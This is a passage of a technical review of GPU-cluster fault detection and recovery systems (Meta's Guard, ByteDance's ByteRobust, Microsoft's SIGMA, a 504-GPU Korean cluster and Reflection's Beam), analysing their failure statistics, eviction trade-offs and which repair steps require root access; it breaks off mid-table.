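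The same applies to the time per training step, Guard's main signal. It is a good measure of whether a fault matters, and without it, the operators in *From Detection to Recovery* noticed slow servers only when one training session ran more slowly than another. But every server in a synchronous job has the same step time, so operators need the hardware readings to identify the one at fault.

Guard flags a server only if several readings stay abnormal over consecutive time windows, which filters out brief disturbances. Liu and colleagues don't give the length of the windows or how far a reading has to deviate, so another operator would have to work out these settings itself.

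### Three responses to a flagged server

What happens next depends on how much the job has slowed down:

- **No measurable effect:** the job continues with the server in it, and Guard watches the server more closely until it can be tested.
- **A steady slowdown of about 10%:** Guard waits for the next checkpoint before it acts.
- **A slowdown of 20% or more, or a stall:** Guard restarts the job immediately with a healthy replacement.

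The thresholds look reasonable. If a restart takes 10 minutes, as it could in Meta's largest jobs, a job whose steps take 10% longer would run for almost two hours before losing that much time, and one whose steps take 20% longer would run for an hour. Restarting just after a checkpoint also leaves the job with almost no work to repeat.

Wu and colleagues would wait longer before restarting a job. The computing slowdowns in their single-server tests lasted only 10 minutes on average, so many would have ended before a restart saved any time. Their system first does nothing, then moves work away from slow GPUs, then rearranges the job so that congested links carry less traffic. It restarts the job only as a last resort. This makes sense on a shared cluster, where other people's programs cause many of the slowdowns. A failed adapter or a broken fan won't recover on its own, so for those faults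 it seems better to replace the server early.

### Testing the server alone and in pairs

Once a flagged server is out of the job, Guard tests it for one to two hours. It first tests the server alone, measuring how much arithmetic each GPU can sustain and how fast each pair of GPUs can exchange data over NVLink. Liu and colleagues show servers that had passed burn-in but whose GPUs performed unequally in this test.

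The server then runs a communication test with one other server. The team also tried groups of four and eight, which were somewhat more sensitive, but two servers were enough to reveal most network faults, so the test can stay small. The partner must be known to be healthy, because a slow result doesn't show which of the two servers is at fault.

Guard runs these tests after an alarm or a repair and doesn't test the whole cluster at regular intervals. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test, lasting 2 to 2.5 hours, for servers that return from repair.

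Conference slides by Liu and colleagues describe the repair process for servers that fail. If the server reports GPU or network errors, the system reboots it and reinstalls its drivers. If the errors persist, the system sets the server up again from scratch, and if that also fails, it replaces the server. A slow server that reports no errors appears to go straight to replacement, without anyone finding out why it was slow.

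### What Guard improved

Liu and colleagues compare four setups, each with more of Guard than the one before:

| Setup | Mean time to failure | "Human interval" | Compute utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burn-in and communication tests only | 6.6 hours | 5.6 hours | 5% |
| With the offline tests added | 8.1 hours | 2.0 hours | 10% |
| With online monitoring as well | 9.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 14% |
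| With improved offline tests | 16.7 hours | 0.5 hours | 17% |

Compute utilization, the share of the GPUs' theoretical maximum arithmetic that goes into training the model, more than tripled. The paper's headline claim is a smaller improvement of up to 1.7 times, which matches the increase from 10% to 17%. The average training step also fell from 17 to 10 seconds, and the variation in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%.

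The offline tests seem to have helped more than the online monitoring. Adding the monitoring raised the mean time to failure by only 14%, while improving the offline tests raised it by a further 82%. The paper doesn't explain what changed in the tests.

The "human interval" column is the most relevant to staff access and also the least clear. The paper never defines it, calling it an "interval" in some places and "human intervention time" in others. It probably shows how long people spend on each failure, since Liu and colleagues present the fall as a success. A fall in the time between interventions would mean that Guard had made things much worse, with someone having to step in every half hour. If this guess about the column is right, staff went from 5.6 hours of work every 6.6 hours to half an hour every 16.7 hours, a reduction of about 96%.

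I would also be careful about crediting Guard with all of the improvement. -

The paper doesn't say whether the four setups ran at the same time or one after another over several months. If they ran in sequence, the team may have fixed other problems between runs, such as the processor settings. Even at 17%, the job left most of the hardware's arithmetic capacity unused, so grey servers were probably not its only problem.

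### Most alarms can be false

Liu and colleagues tested Guard's classification on 1,000 healthy and 1,000 faulty samples. Guard wrongly flagged 124 of the healthy ones (12.4%) and missed 78 of the faulty ones (7.8%). In a real cluster, healthy servers greatly outnumber faulty ones, so a larger share of Guard's alarms would be false than in this test.

In a cluster of 1,000 servers where 1%, or 10, are faulty, Guard would flag about 9 of the faulty servers. It would also flag 12.4% of the 990 healthy ones, or about 123. Only 9 of the 132 flagged servers, or 7%, would be faulty. The table repeats the calculation for a cluster where 10% of servers are faulty, which is close to Microsoft's figure. The last row assumes a second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first test's.

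| In a cluster of 1,000 servers | 1% faulty | 10% faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty servers flagged | 9 of 10 | 92 of 100 |
| Healthy servers flagged | 123 of 990 | 112 of 900 |
| Share of flagged servers that are faulty | 7% | 45% |
| The same share after a second test | 36% | 86% |

The second test makes a big difference, although it also lets a few more faulty servers back into service. The real figures could be better or worse than these, because the paper gives no separate error rates for the offline tests and doesn't report how often a server faces the classification. Minder's precision looks far better, since 90% of the machines it flagged were faulty. But Deng and colleagues presumably measured this mostly on cases where a machine really had failed, which makes false alarms much less likely.

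False alarms do little harm if the operator has spare servers. If the 132 alarms came over a week and each server spent two hours in testing, the cluster would lose less than 0.2% of its capacity. But restarting the job for each of the 123 healthy servers, at 10 minutes per restart, would waste about 20 hours. Guard's tiers avoid most of that waste, because a healthy server rarely slows the job and can stay in it until a convenient time.

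An operator that had an engineer log in after every alarm would need 132 logins to find 9 faults. Automatic testing avoids those logins but leaves a little hardware idle.

### Where a person remained

Guard's repair process still had one manual step. If a server came back three times within a week, a person marked it for termination, and it skipped the remaining repairs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar policy with two strikes for each health check.

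The rule is a sensible response to the false alarms. Under the same assumptions as before, with 1% of servers faulty, about 81% of the servers that Guard flags three times in a row are really faulty. Xiong and colleagues also found that some servers fail repeatedly. The average gap between incidents was 719 hours after a server's first incident but only 152 hours after its twentieth. However, software could apply the rule as well as an engineer could, and marking a server for termination doesn't require logging in to it.

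### Which steps need privileges on the server

Liu and colleagues don't discuss security or say which accounts Guard uses. But Amazon has published some of the monitoring tools, and the *ec2* page of their documentation shows that they reboot and terminate servers through calls to EC2, Amazon's server rental service. A program needs permission from EC2 to make such a call, but it doesn't have to log in to the server.

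Some of the detection can run inside the training job's environment. Amazon's *cuda* page describes a monitor that the job starts as a separate process to check for GPU error codes. *Enable GPU straggler detection*, from CoreWeave, another GPU rental company, describes a plugin that loads in the training job and identifies the GPU that has fallen behind the others. The training code can already read the weights, so running the detector in the job's environment doesn't require giving anyone else access to them.

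| Step | What it requires | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing each training step | Only the job itself | – |
| Reading GPU and network sensors | A monitoring program on the server | Whether Guard's runs on the host or beside the job |
| Swapping a server out of the job | Control of the job scheduler | Who holds it |
| Testing the withdrawn server | Use of its GPUs and network, without the real model | Whether the tests run with root |
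| Rebooting or terminating it | Permission to call EC2, in the published tools | Whether Guard's own repair process does the same |
| Reinstalling drivers | Root on the server's operating system, or the power to replace that system from outside | Which of the two Guard uses |

Reinstalling drivers is the step that most clearly needs administrative control. If the team rents virtual machines, it may need root only inside the virtual machine, not on the host. By this stage the server has left the job, so the model is no longer running on it, although checkpoint files could remain on its disks. An operator could therefore limit the repair program to withdrawn servers and erase their disks before it runs.

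Terminating a rented server solves the problem only for the team that rented it. Someone at the cloud provider still has to find and repair the fault before another customer gets the same hardware, and Liu and colleagues don't cover that work.

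## ByteDance's ByteRobust: replacing suspect servers before diagnosing them

Guard deals with one suspect server at a time, but an operator often knows only that one of several servers must be bad. In that case, ByteDance removes them all at once and looks for the faulty one later. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that does this, ByteRobust, which had run on the company's clusters for over a year when the paper was published.

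ByteRobust's first design rule is "Prioritize rapid isolation, not precise localization". Deng and colleagues write that ByteDance previously tried to find the exact fault first. Engineers from the training, network, storage and hardware teams would read logs and run commands on the servers of a stalled job, sometimes for days.

### From the first alarm to a restart

ByteRobust has a controller outside the training job, which makes the decisions, and an agent on each server, which collects data and carries out instructions. They work through these steps until training runs normally again:

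1. While the job runs, the agent checks the network, the GPUs and the operating system every few seconds. If a GPU or disk has clearly failed, the controller evicts the server (removes it from the job) and restarts training with a replacement. It usually waits for a second network alert within five minutes, because a dropped link often comes back by itself.
2. If the job crashes for no clear reason or the loss becomes NaN, ByteRobust stops the job and tests the servers. It runs NVIDIA's diagnostic tool on the GPUs, then tests the connections inside each server, then has each server exchange data with its neighbours. It evicts any server that fails.
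3. If every server passes, ByteRobust assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job on the same servers.
4. If the job crashes again, ByteRobust goes back to an earlier version of the training code, since engineers keep changing the code during a run.
5. If the older code crashes too, ByteRobust replays a reduced version of the training on small groups of servers to find the faulty one.

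The checks in the first step detect a lost GPU in 10 seconds and a crashed network card in 30. Without them, ByteRobust would have to wait about 10 minutes for the communication software to time out.

The replay in the last step needs only two rounds. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, servers with consecutive numbers train together in groups of four, and the error appears in the group 12–15. In the second round, every sixth server goes into the same group, and the error appears in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only server 13 is in both groups. Two rounds would also be enough for 1,200 servers, provided that only one server is faulty and the error appears both times. Two faulty servers could leave four suspects, and the replay could miss an occasional fault, as Meta's replay test could.

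### Evicting the whole group

Hangs and slowdowns need a different method, because they produce no error message and affect every server at once. ByteRobust collects stack traces, which list the functions each program is running. Most healthy servers have identical traces, so ByteRobust treats the servers in the largest matching sets as healthy and checks what the remaining servers have in common. Often they belong to the same parallel group, such as the servers that hold consecutive layers of one copy of the model.

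In one example with 16 servers, servers 0–11 have finished their calculations and are waiting to exchange gradients. Server 15 is stuck in an earlier operation, and servers 12–14 are stuck sending data to one another or waiting to receive it. Servers 12–15 form one pipeline, so ByteRobust evicts all four without identifying server 15 as the cause of the hang. If a job is only slow, ByteRobust compares traces five times at 10-second intervals and evicts the group that stood out most.

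In a 9,600-GPU job, such a group has eight servers, and usually only one or two are faulty. Evicting the whole group could also destroy part of the latest checkpoint, which ByteRobust keeps in the servers' memory and on their disks. ByteRobust therefore stores a second copy of each part on a server outside the group.

Warm standby servers then take over. They have already passed a health check and loaded the training software, and they wait in a low-power mode. In ByteDance's tests, they made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast. *TrainMover* (2024) reports a similar technique that limited downtime to about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs.

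### How many incidents each step resolved

Over three months, ByteRobust identified 38,236 explicit failures, which come with an error message or another clear sign of their source, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as hangs. The paper's table adds up to 39,687 and 6,096 instead. This is probably a slip, since the totals would match exactly if Wan and colleagues had counted 148 NaN errors as explicit and left out 1,599 network errors. By either count, about 87% of failures were explicit. But the figures cover 778,135 training jobs, most of them presumably small, so the largest runs could look quite different.

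The first of two jobs on 9,600 GPUs trained a dense model for three months, and its effective training time reached 97%. That figure later fell slightly, after engineers introduced new code for long texts and the cluster began to fail more often. At 97%, a 90-day job loses about 65 hours, or an average of 22 minutes for each of the job's 175 incidents.

| How ByteRobust resolved the incident | Dense model, three months | Mixture-of-experts model, one month |
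| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic checks, eviction and restart | 128 (73.1%) | 71 (56.8%) |
| Stack traces and eviction of a group | 15 (8.6%) | 9 (7.2%) |
| Return to older code | 12 (6.9%) | 14 (11.2%) |
| Planned code or data change, applied without replacing servers | 20 (11.4%) | 31 (24.8%) |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

These numbers include only incidents that one of the four mechanisms resolved, so they can't show how often an engineer had to step in.

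Wan and colleagues also report on 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each. Evictions based on the checks during training resolved 32.52% of failures, restarts on the same servers 22.70%, returns to older code 9.20% and replays 1.23%. Many of the remaining failures, about a third of the total, probably ended with an eviction after the stop-time tests or the stack-trace analysis, but some may have gone to engineers. The sample may also be small, because the four percentages are consistent with as few as 163 failures, of which only two would have needed a replay.

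### How often a restart is enough

The 22.7% is far below the 73% that Kim and colleagues cite from a study with 256 GPUs. That study, *Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), looked at errors during a GPT-3 training exercise on Alibaba's cloud.

The two figures measure different things. He and colleagues count the temporary errors that a restart can usually clear. ByteRobust restarts a job on the same servers only after it has evicted the obviously bad ones and the others have passed their tests. If it evicts a server that would have recovered after a restart, that failure doesn't count towards the 22.7%. ByteDance's training code also changed constantly, which can introduce bugs that a restart doesn't fix. So 22.7% is probably too low an estimate of the share of failures that a restart could fix.

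The 73% is also hard to reconcile with another figure from He and colleagues, who write that hardware faults required removing a server in 37% of cases. If both are shares of all errors, they add up to 110%, so the categories must overlap or one of the numbers is wrong.

The difference matters for an operator with few spare servers. If a restart clears most failures, the operator should try one first and keep its spares for broken hardware. Both figures support the same conclusion about access, since restarting a job requires control of the job and no login to the host. A restart can still take a long time if the software is slow to detect the fault. In He and colleagues' example, the restart took 68 minutes, including 30 minutes in which the job hung until the communication software timed out.

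### Seven idle servers or a stalled job

Suppose a 9,600-GPU job hangs and the stack traces point to a group of eight servers, one of which is faulty. The faulty server would be out of use anyway, but evicting the whole group also removes seven healthy servers, or 56 GPUs. If the operator needs a day to confirm they are healthy, the cluster loses 56 × 24 = 1,344 GPU-hours.

If the job waits while an engineer searches for the faulty server, it loses 9,600 GPU-hours every hour.

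| What happens | GPU-hours lost |
| --- | --- |
| Seven healthy servers sit idle for a day | 1,344 |
| Seven healthy servers sit idle for a week | 9,408 |
| The job stalls for 30 minutes, slightly less than the average manual search in Deng and colleagues' data | 4,800 |
| The job stalls for 90 minutes, about as long as one manual diagnosis at ByteDance | 14,400 |
| The job stalls for a day | 230,400 |

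*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that engineers can spend hours or even days finding the faulty server in a very large job, and that more failures may occur in the meantime.

If clearing the healthy servers takes a day, eviction wastes fewer GPU-hours whenever the search would take more than 8.4 minutes. An engineer who has to respond to an alert and log in will rarely be that fast. ByteRobust can take longer than that just to suspect a hang, since one of its triggers is 10 minutes without network traffic. Those 10 minutes waste 1,600 GPU-hours, more than the seven idle servers waste in a day.

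Eviction makes less sense for a small job. With 512 GPUs, 1,344 GPU-hours are equivalent to a stall of more than two and a half hours, so a half-hour search would waste fewer GPU-hours than the eviction. The eight servers would also be an eighth of the cluster, and few operators of that size would have eight spares ready.

A manual search is also the weakest alternative to compare with. The tool that Salpekar and colleagues describe usually identifies a single server within seconds. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, proposes comparing GPUs that do the same work in different copies of the model and flagging any that differ from the majority. To detect slow GPUs and silent data corruption, SCOUT repeats small parts of the real training alongside the live job, because tests on a server removed from the job can miss faults that appear only under real conditions.

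If such tools work reliably, the operator no longer needs to evict healthy servers. This would save little GPU time, since 56 GPUs are only 0.6% of a 9,600-GPU job. The bigger advantage would be needing fewer spares and having fewer servers to examine.

### Too few spares, and a queue

ByteRobust seems to keep too few standby servers to replace a group that it evicts. ByteDance estimates how many servers are likely to fail at the same time and keeps enough standbys for 99% of cases. For a test job with 1,024 servers, that meant four standbys. If a 9,600-GPU job had a similar pool, evicting one group of eight servers would use all four, and the job would have to wait while four more servers loaded their software and passed their checks. ByteDance's estimate is based on servers failing independently and doesn't seem to include the healthy servers that ByteRobust removes on purpose.

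Twelve standbys would fix this. They would cover the eviction of a whole group with four to spare, and would add only 1% to the number of servers in a 1,200-server job. Meta keeps a much larger share of its newest cluster in reserve, though mostly for other reasons.

Reinforcement learning, in which some GPUs update the model while others generate answers for it to learn from, is harder for ByteRobust to handle. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*, point out that the GPUs generating answers often wait for outside tools, so a healthy GPU can look as if it has stopped working. ByteRobust also restarts the whole task after any failure and loses unfinished answers. Their system restarts only the failed part and uses answer-generating servers as standbys. In a test on 256 GPUs with frequent faults that they injected, it reached an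 effective training time of over 80%, compared with 60% for ByteRobust.

Every eviction also adds to the queue of servers waiting to be examined. If the 15 group evictions in the three-month job removed eight servers each and the other 128 evictions removed one each, the queue received about 250 servers, or almost three a day. Around 100 of them would have been healthy servers from the evicted groups. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) uses maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs. The tickets record the GPU, the type of fault, when it occurred and, in some cases, when the ticket was closed. Neither paper reports how long servers usually wait.

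A wrong decision in the queue can also put a bad server back into a job. In their discussion of silent data corruption, Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of faults. An operator that relied on it alone would return three in ten faulty servers to service, and Meta's seven servers that corrupted data showed how often one bad server can stop a job. ByteDance therefore also runs an exact-match test like Meta's, using a small model on each server.

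### The cases that went to engineers

Wan and colleagues don't say how many incidents needed an engineer, but they describe several:

- GPU errors made a job hang, and finding the cause by hand took more than an hour and a half.
- Some GPUs made errors only with certain types of data. Engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress tests to find the servers.
- A job hung while it was evaluating the model. ByteRobust evicted six servers and restarted training. Several days of stress tests then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores.
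- A job slowed down because NVIDIA's diagnostic tool had removed a setting that fixed the GPUs' clock speed.
- When a return to older code fixes a crash, ByteRobust leaves it to the teams responsible to examine the newer code while training continues.

The evaluation hang best shows what ByteDance gains from eviction. The diagnosis took days, but it did not delay the job or the replacements for the four healthy servers, and nobody had to do it on a server that was still training the model. In the first case, people probably did work on the servers of a stalled job, and ByteRobust's stack-trace analysis now handles such hangs.

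NaN errors remain slow to resolve even with ByteRobust, taking 71 minutes on average and up to two hours. CUDA errors, the most common kind of GPU software error, took an average of 93 seconds. An engineer might want to log in to the servers while a NaN error is being resolved, but ByteRobust's tests and replays don't require this.

ByteRobust needs considerable privileges. Its agent runs in the same container as the training code and takes stack traces with py-spy, a tool that reads the memory of a running program. Its controller can replace the training code on every server, so anyone who can change the controller could probably reach the weights without logging in to a server by hand. Wan and colleagues don't discuss who holds host root at ByteDance.

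## New hardware and smaller clusters: SIGMA, a 504-GPU run and Beam

Meta, Amazon and ByteDance have large infrastructure teams and mostly ran GPUs they already knew well. An operator with new chips or only a few engineers might get worse results from the same methods. Some evidence on this comes from a Microsoft cluster with immature chips, a 504-GPU cluster in South Korea, and the rented servers on which the start-up Reflection AI trained its first model.

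### Microsoft's early-life accelerators

*SIGMA* (2025), a technical report from Microsoft Research, covers a cluster of 1,688 to 2,144 AI accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) between March and early August 2025. The team calls the chips "early-life" and doesn't name their maker.

At first, the cluster of just over 1,600 accelerators had 5.52 disruptions a day, or about one per 7,000 accelerator-hours, which is roughly seven times Llama 3's failure rate. Many of the faults had no clear error code, so alarms designed for older GPUs missed them. Many jobs also failed within 5 to 20 minutes, while they were still loading data or a checkpoint, which suggests that some servers were faulty before the jobs began.

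The team therefore started testing servers before each job, an approach it took from Microsoft's earlier SuperBench work. It also wrote rules for known faults. When a fault matches a rule, software withdraws the server and restarts the job on healthy ones. The software may then reboot the server or send a repair ticket to Azure, the Microsoft cloud division that runs the physical hosts.

| 2025 | Hardware failures recovered automatically | Average job recovery | Time to detect a bad server | Time to validate its replacement | Total |
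| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 43.5% | 2.5 hours | 26.8 hours | 28.8 hours | 55.5 hours |
| April | 87.5% | 22 minutes | 15.7 hours | 15.3 hours | 31.1 hours |
| May | 91.7% | 45 minutes | 11.7 hours | 17.2 hours | 28.9 hours |
| June | 96.0% | 7 minutes | 6.7 hours | 10.0 hours | 16.7 hours |
| July | 97.8% | 10 minutes | 1.1 hours | 4.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| August | – | – | 0.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 5.0 hours |

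The percentages in the first column may be based on few failures. They are consistent with as few as 25 failures in June and 46 in July, with one each month needing a person. The March figure is also doubtful, because the team writes elsewhere that job recovery that month relied entirely on people. But the trend is large and steady, and the longest uninterrupted run on at least 1,440 accelerators also grew, from 24 hours in March to 80 in July. New hardware seems to have delayed automation by a few months.

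I would put less weight on the team's headline claim that utilization rose 7.9-fold, because most of the rise came from giving the cluster more work. In March, jobs used only 12% of the cluster's hours, although 86% were available.

### What the five hours leave out

The total in the table is the sum of the detection and validation times. It excludes repair time because the team assumed a replacement was available immediately. The team acknowledges that, in practice, the accelerator supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on repair time.

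*SIGMA* also gives a second pair of figures for returning a server to use, 116.4 hours at first and 11.9 hours later, without explaining how they relate to the table. These longer times look more realistic than the table's. At 5.52 disruptions a day and 116.4 hours each, about 27 servers would be out of use at any moment. If each server holds eight accelerators, that is 11% to 13% of the cluster, close to the almost 14% of capacity that was unavailable in March. If the longer times are right, waiting for replacement hardware took about 61 hours per server in March and about 7 hours later, which is still more than detection and validation combined.

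Much of the original delay came from the handover between two teams. The training platform's staff had to notice a hardware fault and file a ticket, and Azure's staff then checked the fault again before taking the host out of service. Now Azure's software accepts the diagnostic data in the ticket and takes the host out of service immediately. The platform's virtual machine moves to a healthy host, which has to pass validation before it gets any work.

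This arrangement also separates the two kinds of access. The platform's staff work inside virtual machines and don't need host root to get a bad host replaced. Azure still diagnoses some hosts by hand, but only after taking them out of service.

### Faults that no rule covered

Someone still had to investigate each new kind of fault before the software could recognize it, so the team built language-model agents to help. In July 2025, a job on 2,048 accelerators stopped because of NaN errors that had spread across the cluster. The agents compared the servers' readings with one another and with those from earlier jobs, and narrowed the search to seven servers and then to one. Isolating that server confirmed the diagnosis.

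In another case, the same error message could come from a user's programming mistake or from failing memory. Within an hour, the agents wrote a rule that distinguished the two causes.

Engineers had so far used the agents only offline, partly because an unreliable rule could take healthy servers out of the live cluster. The agents ran on 2025 models, so this caution may already be out of date.

The longest investigations mostly found faults in code and model settings rather than broken servers. *SIGMA* lists three training failures that took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose. The first was a bug in the attention code for the new chips. The other two came from the team's own model settings, including badly chosen starting weights that wasted 15 days of training. New hardware made such problems slower to solve because engineers couldn't easily tell whether the chips or the model was at fault. To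 find the cause, they needed the model's code and checkpoints, which the training team already has.

To rule out the chips as the cause earlier, the team now runs each part of a model on both the new hardware and an established platform and compares the results after ten training steps. The following 75-day run had one such problem.

### 504 GPUs and three spare servers

The South Korean cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had 63 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each. Its main job, training the 102-billion-parameter model Solar Open in late 2025, needed 60 of the servers. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage built the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA supplied the hardware, and VAST Data supplied the storage.

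Lablup counted 17 failure events in 55 days. Counted by server, there were 21 failures: 13 GPU hardware faults, four slow servers and four failures with no known cause. They occurred in 14 periods of downtime, or one per 47,500 GPU-hours, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate from Llama 3. With 504 GPUs, that is one every four days.

Only 10 of the 21 failures came with a GPU error code that identified the server. Lablup later tested whether it could have detected those ten statistically, by comparing hundreds of readings from each server with those from its peers. The method detected all ten, but only two before the error code appeared. It would also have raised about 0.84 false alarms a day, or 46 over the 55 days.

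Operators removed suspect servers by hand. Their workaround was to start a small job on each one so that the scheduler couldn't choose it for the large job. This required access to the scheduler but not a login to the host.

Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days. Lablup reports how much of each server's time outside the big job overlapped with a small job, but not how many excluded servers had confirmed faults. For the three most excluded servers, the overlap was 100%, 69% and 97%, so operators were mostly keeping them out on purpose. For another server, it was 4% of 393 hours, because the scheduler had usually picked 60 other servers.

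None of the three most excluded servers appears among the ten failures with an error code, while the server with the 4% overlap appears twice. Operators seem to have excluded servers mainly because they were slow or suspect. But a server that rarely joins the big job also has fewer chances to fail in it.

These precautions used up the spares. With three suspect servers set aside, one more failure left 59, too few for the job to start. The shortage got worse when nobody renewed the GPU software licences after technicians replaced some hardware. The repaired servers couldn't rejoin the cluster, and restarts failed for hours. A licence that moves between servers solved the licensing problem.

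### Automatic retries and night shifts

Lablup's software could automatically restart a failed job about 10 minutes after each failure. Lablup reports that these restarts succeeded in 33.3% of cases, compared with 12.5% for sessions that people started by hand.

The comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it counts each chain of automatic retries as one case. Four of the 12 chains succeeded, but the 12 chains contained 61 retries in total, so only about 7% of retries worked. Excluding one chain that failed 30 times in a row, the success rate per retry is 13%, about the same as for people. Most of the chains that failed had software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix.

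Automatic retries helped mainly at night and on weekends. People restarted the job after a median of 2 minutes, compared with 11 for the software, but they sometimes took more than seven hours. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries, based on only four recoveries, and 3.3 hours without them. The slowest manual recovery took 53 hours.

The hardest diagnosis on this cluster involved storage. The 60-server job took more than eight hours to start, though tests on two to four servers had not shown the problem. Each server's traffic looked normal, but together the servers sent so many small, scattered reads that they overwhelmed the storage system's index. The five companies found this by putting their measurements on one timeline. They then split the data files differently and changed some storage settings, which cut the start-up time to under eight minutes. Sharing monitoring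 data was the decisive step, and it doesn't require giving five companies root on the servers.

### Beam's repair service

Reflection AI rents its GPUs. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports deals worth $6.3 billion with SpaceX and $1 billion with Nebius. Reflection has published Beam's weights, so it has less reason to fear theft of the finished model than a company that keeps its weights secret.

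According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection looked at existing repair tools, some of them open source, and built its own service:

1. A program on every GPU server runs passive checks. If any check fails, the scheduler gives the server no new jobs.
2. A separate system tries to repair the server. Depending on the fault, it reboots it, cuts and restores its power, or hands it to the supplier.
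3. A two-strike rule picks out servers that keep failing the same health check.
4. As in the Guard system of Liu and colleagues, a repaired server has to pass a test before it can join a job. The test takes 2 to 2.5 hours, stresses the GPUs, processors and network connections, and also applies to new servers.

Beam's pretraining ran on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days and restarted 103 times. Excluding 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work, it restarted every 4.7 hours on average, or once per 29,000 GPU-hours. The job used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, as at Meta's Prometheus. Reflection ran less important jobs on the other eight until it needed them as spares.

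Training resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes but took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it fully recovered. Reflection estimates that a typical restart sets training back about an hour.

Effective training time was 73.2% until a planned relaunch and 92.3% for the last fifth of the training steps. The relaunch introduced many fixes at once, including better hardware detection, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint schedule. The other work on the cluster counts as lost time and may explain part of the difference. If all of it came before the relaunch, excluding it would raise the earlier figure to about 81%, which still leaves a sizeable improvement on the same cluster within one month.

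In the later reinforcement learning run, on about 10,500 GPUs, software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. Automatic recovery failed in two cases, and a person restored service. Seven other recovery attempts were interrupted, and the record for the last case is unclear. Staff sometimes had to stop a program that kept crashing, or mark a server as unhealthy when the software was too slow to do so.

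Reflection had two people on call at any time, in 24-hour shifts. They received an alert if the job had not recovered within the expected time or if the training measurements jumped. They recorded every failure and fix in a shared logbook, so the next shift could look up a fault someone had already solved.

### Why these tasks stayed with people

| Task | Where | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
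| Diagnosing a new kind of server fault | *SIGMA* | Novelty |
| Tracing bad numbers to the chip, its software or the model | *SIGMA* | Novelty |
| Finding and excluding slow servers | 504-GPU cluster | Missing software |
| Explaining the eight-hour start-up | 504-GPU cluster | Novelty, and data spread over five companies |
| Renewing licences after a hardware replacement | 504-GPU cluster | Dependence on a supplier |
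| Stopping programs that kept crashing | Beam | Missing software |
| Restoring power and shared storage | Beam | Dependence on a supplier |
| Servicing broken hardware | *SIGMA*, Beam | Dependence on a supplier |

The newness of the hardware had the most obvious effect, but that effect faded quickly. Microsoft's cluster started with a failure rate far above Llama 3's, and Microsoft took about four months to automate nearly all of the cluster's job recoveries. An operator with new hardware can probably expect its engineers to investigate many faults themselves for a few months.

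Missing software can be easy to add. Lablup writes that a simple configuration change would have let the operators in South Korea record the speed of each training step, the measurement they lacked for spotting slow servers. Even a very small team can automate some checks. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a job on two servers, where a hang wasted about 130 GPU-hours. The team added a 2.71-second check that blocks the launch if, for example, an old program is still using a GPU.

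The effect of team size is harder to separate from that of cluster size. The 504-GPU cluster had the least automation, but automation would also have helped it least. A 60-server session occupied the cluster about 96.6% of the time, so closing the gaps between sessions could have saved only a few percent of its time. Staff could also handle a failure every four days by hand, whereas Reflection's staff would have faced about five restarts a day.

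Dependence on suppliers is the reason least likely to disappear as operators gain experience. Microsoft shortened the wait by connecting its training platform directly to Azure's repair system, but it owns both. A start-up that rents from SpaceX or Nebius has to negotiate for such a connection, and the supplier decides which of its own staff can log in to the host.

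## From alarm to replacement: which steps in repairing a GPU server need root

Staff seem most likely to need root when they repair a faulty server after it has left the training job. Memory errors are a useful example because they caused more interruptions than any other fault in Meta's 32,000-GPU run. Suppose one of a server's eight H100s keeps getting memory errors that its built-in correction can't fix.

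### Ten steps for one server

The first sign is a numbered error code called an Xid. The GPU's driver writes it to the kernel log, the operating system's record of hardware and driver events. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* lists the common codes and what to do about them. Xid 48 means a double-bit memory error. Xid 94 means the damage stayed within one program, which then has to restart. Xid 95 means the damage may have spread, and normally requires an immediate reboot. The GPU replaces a failing memory row with a spare only after a reset or a reboot.

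NVIDIA's management tool, DCGM, collects error counts and temperatures while jobs run. When it reports a serious fault, the scheduler stops sending new jobs to the server and moves the running job elsewhere, though in synchronous training the job has usually crashed by then.

Resetting the GPU requires root, and no program, not even a monitoring tool, must be using the GPU at the time. A tenant with root in a virtual machine can reset an H100 only if the hypervisor permits it. If it doesn't, the tenant has to restart the virtual machine.

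If the errors come back, the server needs deeper tests, such as DCGM's long test, which takes about 30 minutes. According to NVIDIA's *Diagnostics*, DCGM's results don't determine whether a customer can return a part. For that, NVIDIA usually requires its field diagnostic, a separate program that needs exclusive use of the GPU. The instructions in an older NVIDIA manual are to unload the normal GPU driver and install a special kernel module. *HGX Field Diagnostic Tool Usage/Examples*, from the server builder Exxact, shows the H100 version running in a root session, along with a script for unloading the driver.

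| Step | Tool | Privilege | Is the tenant's data in memory? | Can software do it unattended? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the error | Kernel log, DCGM | Read access to logs and sensors | Yes | Yes |
| Block new jobs | Scheduler | Control of the scheduler | Yes | Yes |
| Move the running job off | Scheduler | Control of the scheduler | Yes, until the job ends | Yes, unless a program won't stop |
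| Reset the GPU | nvidia-smi, a command-line tool | Root | Not in use on that GPU, perhaps on the other seven | Yes |
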